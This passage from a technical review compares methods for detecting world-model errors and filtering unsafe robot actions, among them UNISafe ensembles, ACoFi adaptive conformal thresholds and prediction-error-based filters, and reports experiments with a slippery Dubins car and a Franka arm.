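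Three warning scores can be computed from the model itself. The first measures how much the results differ when the same prediction is repeated with different random numbers, much like an ensemble. The second measures how much a predicted latent state changes when it is decoded into an image and encoded again. The third measures how much the prediction keeps shifting while the model is still computing it. Across 9,000 held-out sequences, each score had a rank correlation of about 0.80 with the rollout's error.

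Hansen and Wang also tested how well the scores identify rollouts that are no better than repeating the last frame. They used *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. The three scores reached 0.92 to 0.94, but the amount of motion in the scene alone reached 0.93, so this result is weak evidence that the scores measure ignorance. The scores did better than motion at detecting when the model's predictions don't depend on its actions (0.87 to 0.89 versus 0.80).

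The experiments on new tasks support the claim about data more directly. Without any recordings of ten new tasks, planning with the model scored 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score rose to 0.33 with fifty recordings per task, collected by seeking out transitions with a high warning score, and to 0.36 with expert recordings, but fell to 0.23 with recordings of random actions. Each score comes from only three episodes per task, so small differences may be noise.

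However, networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake, such as expecting dry-road braking on a wet road.

Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, found a further problem that arises even when a rollout starts in an unfamiliar state. They ran 50-step rollouts in Dreamer-style world models on four simulated control tasks, used an extra network to decode body positions from the latent states, and compared these positions with those from a simulator given the same actions.

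The position error grew along the rollouts, but the disagreement between the networks did not. The disagreement stayed low after familiar starts, and after unfamiliar starts it began high but soon fell to the same low level. The imagined motion apparently drifted back to familiar latent states, where the networks agree, although the real body would have been somewhere else. But a model that predicted positions and speeds directly became unstable after an unfamiliar start, and its disagreement stayed high.

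The world models also overestimated future rewards. V could have a similar bias if most familiar states are safe, though Berger and colleagues did not test this. Their evidence for the drift is mainly plots, and they do not yet have a formal explanation for it.

The minimum in the recursion partly protects UNISafe from this effect. If the networks disagree at the moment the car jumps out of the rectangle, that one step makes V negative for every earlier state that can't avoid it, however familiar the later states look. But if the error builds up over many small steps on which the networks agree, UNISafe flags none of them.

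*MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast et al., 2026) replaces the ensemble with a network that learns only from real transitions. The network estimates how far each predicted latent state is from any state that could follow the current one. Its reported AUROC is up to 0.80 on two navigation tasks. This kind of detector is well suited to catching impossible jumps, but it ignores the action, so it has no direct way to reject a prediction that would have been right for a different action.

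### Checking the critic against itself

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, object that UNISafe can keep a robot out of unfamiliar places that are harmless. Their method, ACoFi, leaves the learned V unchanged and adjusts the filter's threshold while the robot is running:

1. Record Q(z,a), the critic's safety value for the action just taken.
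2. When the next image arrives, encode it as z′ and compute R, the critic's usual discounted training target, from l(z) and V(z′).
3. Add max{Q − R, 0} to a list of scores. The score is zero unless the critic was too optimistic.
4. Set q to a high quantile of the list. Allow the next task action only if its Q is at least q + γε + (1−γ) l, where γ is the discount factor, l is now the margin at the new state and ε is a small safety threshold.

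For example, if the critic predicted 0.5 and the target is 0.3, the score is 0.2. Several such scores raise q, so the filter intervenes earlier.

The quantile adapts too. ACoFi uses the quantile at level 1 − αₜ and updates αₜ after every step:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − err),

where err is 1 if the latest score exceeded q and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.04 and each hit raises it by 0.01, so the level is stable when one step in five is a miss. After enough misses, q becomes infinite and the safety policy takes over.

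This rule, called *adaptive conformal inference*, does not need exchangeable data. If αₜ starts at 0.2, the share of misses over T steps differs from 20% by at most 17/T. This limit is 1.7 percentage points after 1,000 steps but 17 points after 100.

In the long run, task actions lead to a learned V below ε in at most about 20% of steps. This bound does not cover actual collisions, so if V is wrong, the robot can crash without violating it.

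In a simulated driving task with camera images, Huriot and colleagues ran each filter 25 times for 1,000 steps:

| Filter | Steps with negative learned V | Goals reached per run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 287 | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140 | 1.16 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.4 | 44 | 1.32 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.1 | 20 | 0.80 |

The adaptive threshold clearly reduced the number of steps that the critic classified as unsafe. But even with the fixed filter, the car reached about 80% fewer goals than with no filter. With the strictest version of ACoFi, it reached almost a third fewer than with the fixed filter. In a simpler Dubins-car test, the car reached all its goals in every run with either filter.

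### Comparing predictions with what the camera shows

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, measure the world model's error directly. Their filter repeats these steps:

1. Encode the new image and measure how far the resulting latent state is from the one the world model predicted for this moment.
2. Add this error to a list, and choose a radius from the list with the same adaptive rule as ACoFi.
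3. Predict the latent state that would follow the proposed task action.
4. Search the ball of that radius around the prediction for the latent state with the lowest V.
5. Filter the action as usual, but with this lowest V.

When predictions are accurate, the ball is small and the filter behaves almost like the plain one. After poor predictions, the filter allows for the next one to be off by a similar amount in the most dangerous direction. A cap on the radius, set from calibration recordings, limits how far the search can move into latent states that don't correspond to any real scene. The radius starts at this cap because the filter has no error measurements yet.

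### The slippery-car test

Cao and Bansal trained a world model on 1,500 recordings of a Dubins car, then added a slippery zone where the car moves 1.5 times as fast. This is dangerous because a faster car turns more widely. With the numbers from the earlier Dubins-car test, raising the speed to 1.5 m/s increases the tightest turning radius from 0.8 m to 1.2 m. The car must therefore start turning 1.20 m from the disc's centre instead of 1.02 m, and a V learned at normal speed is too high between those distances.

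Neither of the earlier alarms went off in time. Every network in UNISafe's ensemble had learned the normal speed, so they all made the same wrong prediction. The disagreement between them stayed below the threshold until the car hit the obstacle, and when mapped, it was not noticeably different in the slippery zone from the rest of the road.

ACoFi's score stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone. Its critic had been trained on rollouts at normal speed and stayed consistent with that wrong model, rating each new state at least as safe as it had predicted. This kind of check can work when V visibly falls, as when a car brakes on a wet road but V was computed for a dry one.

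The prediction error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the zone, because each image showed the car farther along than predicted. The ball grew, the lowest V inside it fell, and the safety policy steered the car away. This comparison shows how the alarms work on one drive but does not measure collision rates.

The formal guarantee for this method is weak. With the settings of the robot experiments below, there is at least a 75% chance that the error exceeds the radius in at most a fraction 0.45 + 17/T of a run's steps, where T is the number of steps. For a ten-second run at 15 steps per second, that limit is about 56%. The guarantee also requires the new run to be exchangeable with the calibration recordings. A slippery floor breaks this assumption, and so can the filter's own interventions if the recordings contain nothing like them. Cao and Bansal state that their method gives no formal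 guarantee of safety.

### Tomatoes and unfinished runs

In the hardware test, a Franka arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. Cao and Bansal tested four filters under three conditions: ordinary throws, throws with a sudden jerk, and throws in which camera images reached the world model ten steps (two-thirds of a second) late. They replayed 20 recorded failures and 20 recorded successes for each filter in each condition, for a total of 480 runs.

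All four filters prevented many of the failures in ordinary throws. With the sudden jerk, the plain filter and ACoFi prevented few failures, while UNISafe and the new method still prevented most. UNISafe flagged the jerk as unfamiliar. With late images, the best of the other filters prevented only half as many failures as the new method. Cao and Bansal suggest that late images are still familiar to UNISafe's ensemble, so its predictions don't diverge.

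Replaying successful throws tests whether a filter spoils them. But a replay follows a fixed sequence of actions, so it can't show whether a task policy would get stuck after the filter intervenes. To test this, the researchers simulated an arm with an active task policy that had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. They deliberately mismatched the world model's timing or delayed its images.

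UNISafe had the fewest failures under these mismatches, but it often left the task unfinished. The arm's complex contacts with objects kept raising the disagreement above the threshold, so the safety policy repeatedly took over. The new method had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than the plain filter or ACoFi. It also left more runs unfinished when the model was mismatched, which Cao and Bansal attribute to a task policy that had never learned to resume after an interruption. An unfinished run is less serious than an irreversible failure such as a toppled vase, because the task can continue later.

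Searching for the lowest V slows the method to about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 17 to 18 for the other filters. This is still within the 67 milliseconds the robot has available.

A more serious limitation is that an error can be observed only after the model has begun to fail. Suppose the slippery zone starts 1.1 m from the disc's centre and extends to the disc. A fast car needs 1.20 m, so it can no longer escape when the first error appears. Ensemble disagreement can give a warning before the robot acts, but only if the situation looks unlike the training data. A filter could use both signals, since they cover different cases.

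Neither signal helps with information that the latent state leaves out, such as the position of the two carts in the previous section.

### Planning around a calibrated error

Another approach is to measure the model's errors before deployment and plan a path that leaves room for them. Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, do this with a planner that works on latent states:

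1. Measure the prediction errors on held-out transitions. Train a network to predict the shape of the error region for each state and action, and set the region's size by conformal calibration.
2. Calibrate the failure classifier so that it accepts at most a chosen share of images that show a failure.
3. Fit an ellipsoid around the latent states in the calibration data, to mark where the model is on familiar ground.
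4. Plan a sequence of actions together with rules for correcting deviations, and calculate a tube around the planned path that should contain the real latent states.
5. Require the whole tube to stay inside the ellipsoid and in the region that the classifier accepts.

The latent state includes recent changes in the encoded image, so it can represent speed. The correction rules limit how much errors can grow from step to step, which keeps the tube narrower than it would be under a fixed sequence of actions.

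The method allows a δ/T chance of leaving the tube at each step, to keep the total chance over T steps below δ. With δ = 5% and T = 50, that is 0.1% per step. Conformal calibration then needs at least 999 held-out transitions, because with fewer the error region would be infinite.

Nath and colleagues tested the planner in simulation and on hardware, in tasks that included moving deformable objects. They report that it had fewer safety violations and reached more goals than other world-model planners and safe-planning methods.

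The guarantee requires the errors during a real run to be exchangeable with those in the calibration data. The ellipsoid makes this more plausible by keeping the robot in familiar latent states, but the planner can still favour states that the classifier wrongly accepts. The dynamics can also change while the latent states still look familiar. For example, if a floor becomes slippery but looks the same, a plan can stay inside the ellipsoid while the real errors exceed the calibrated ones.
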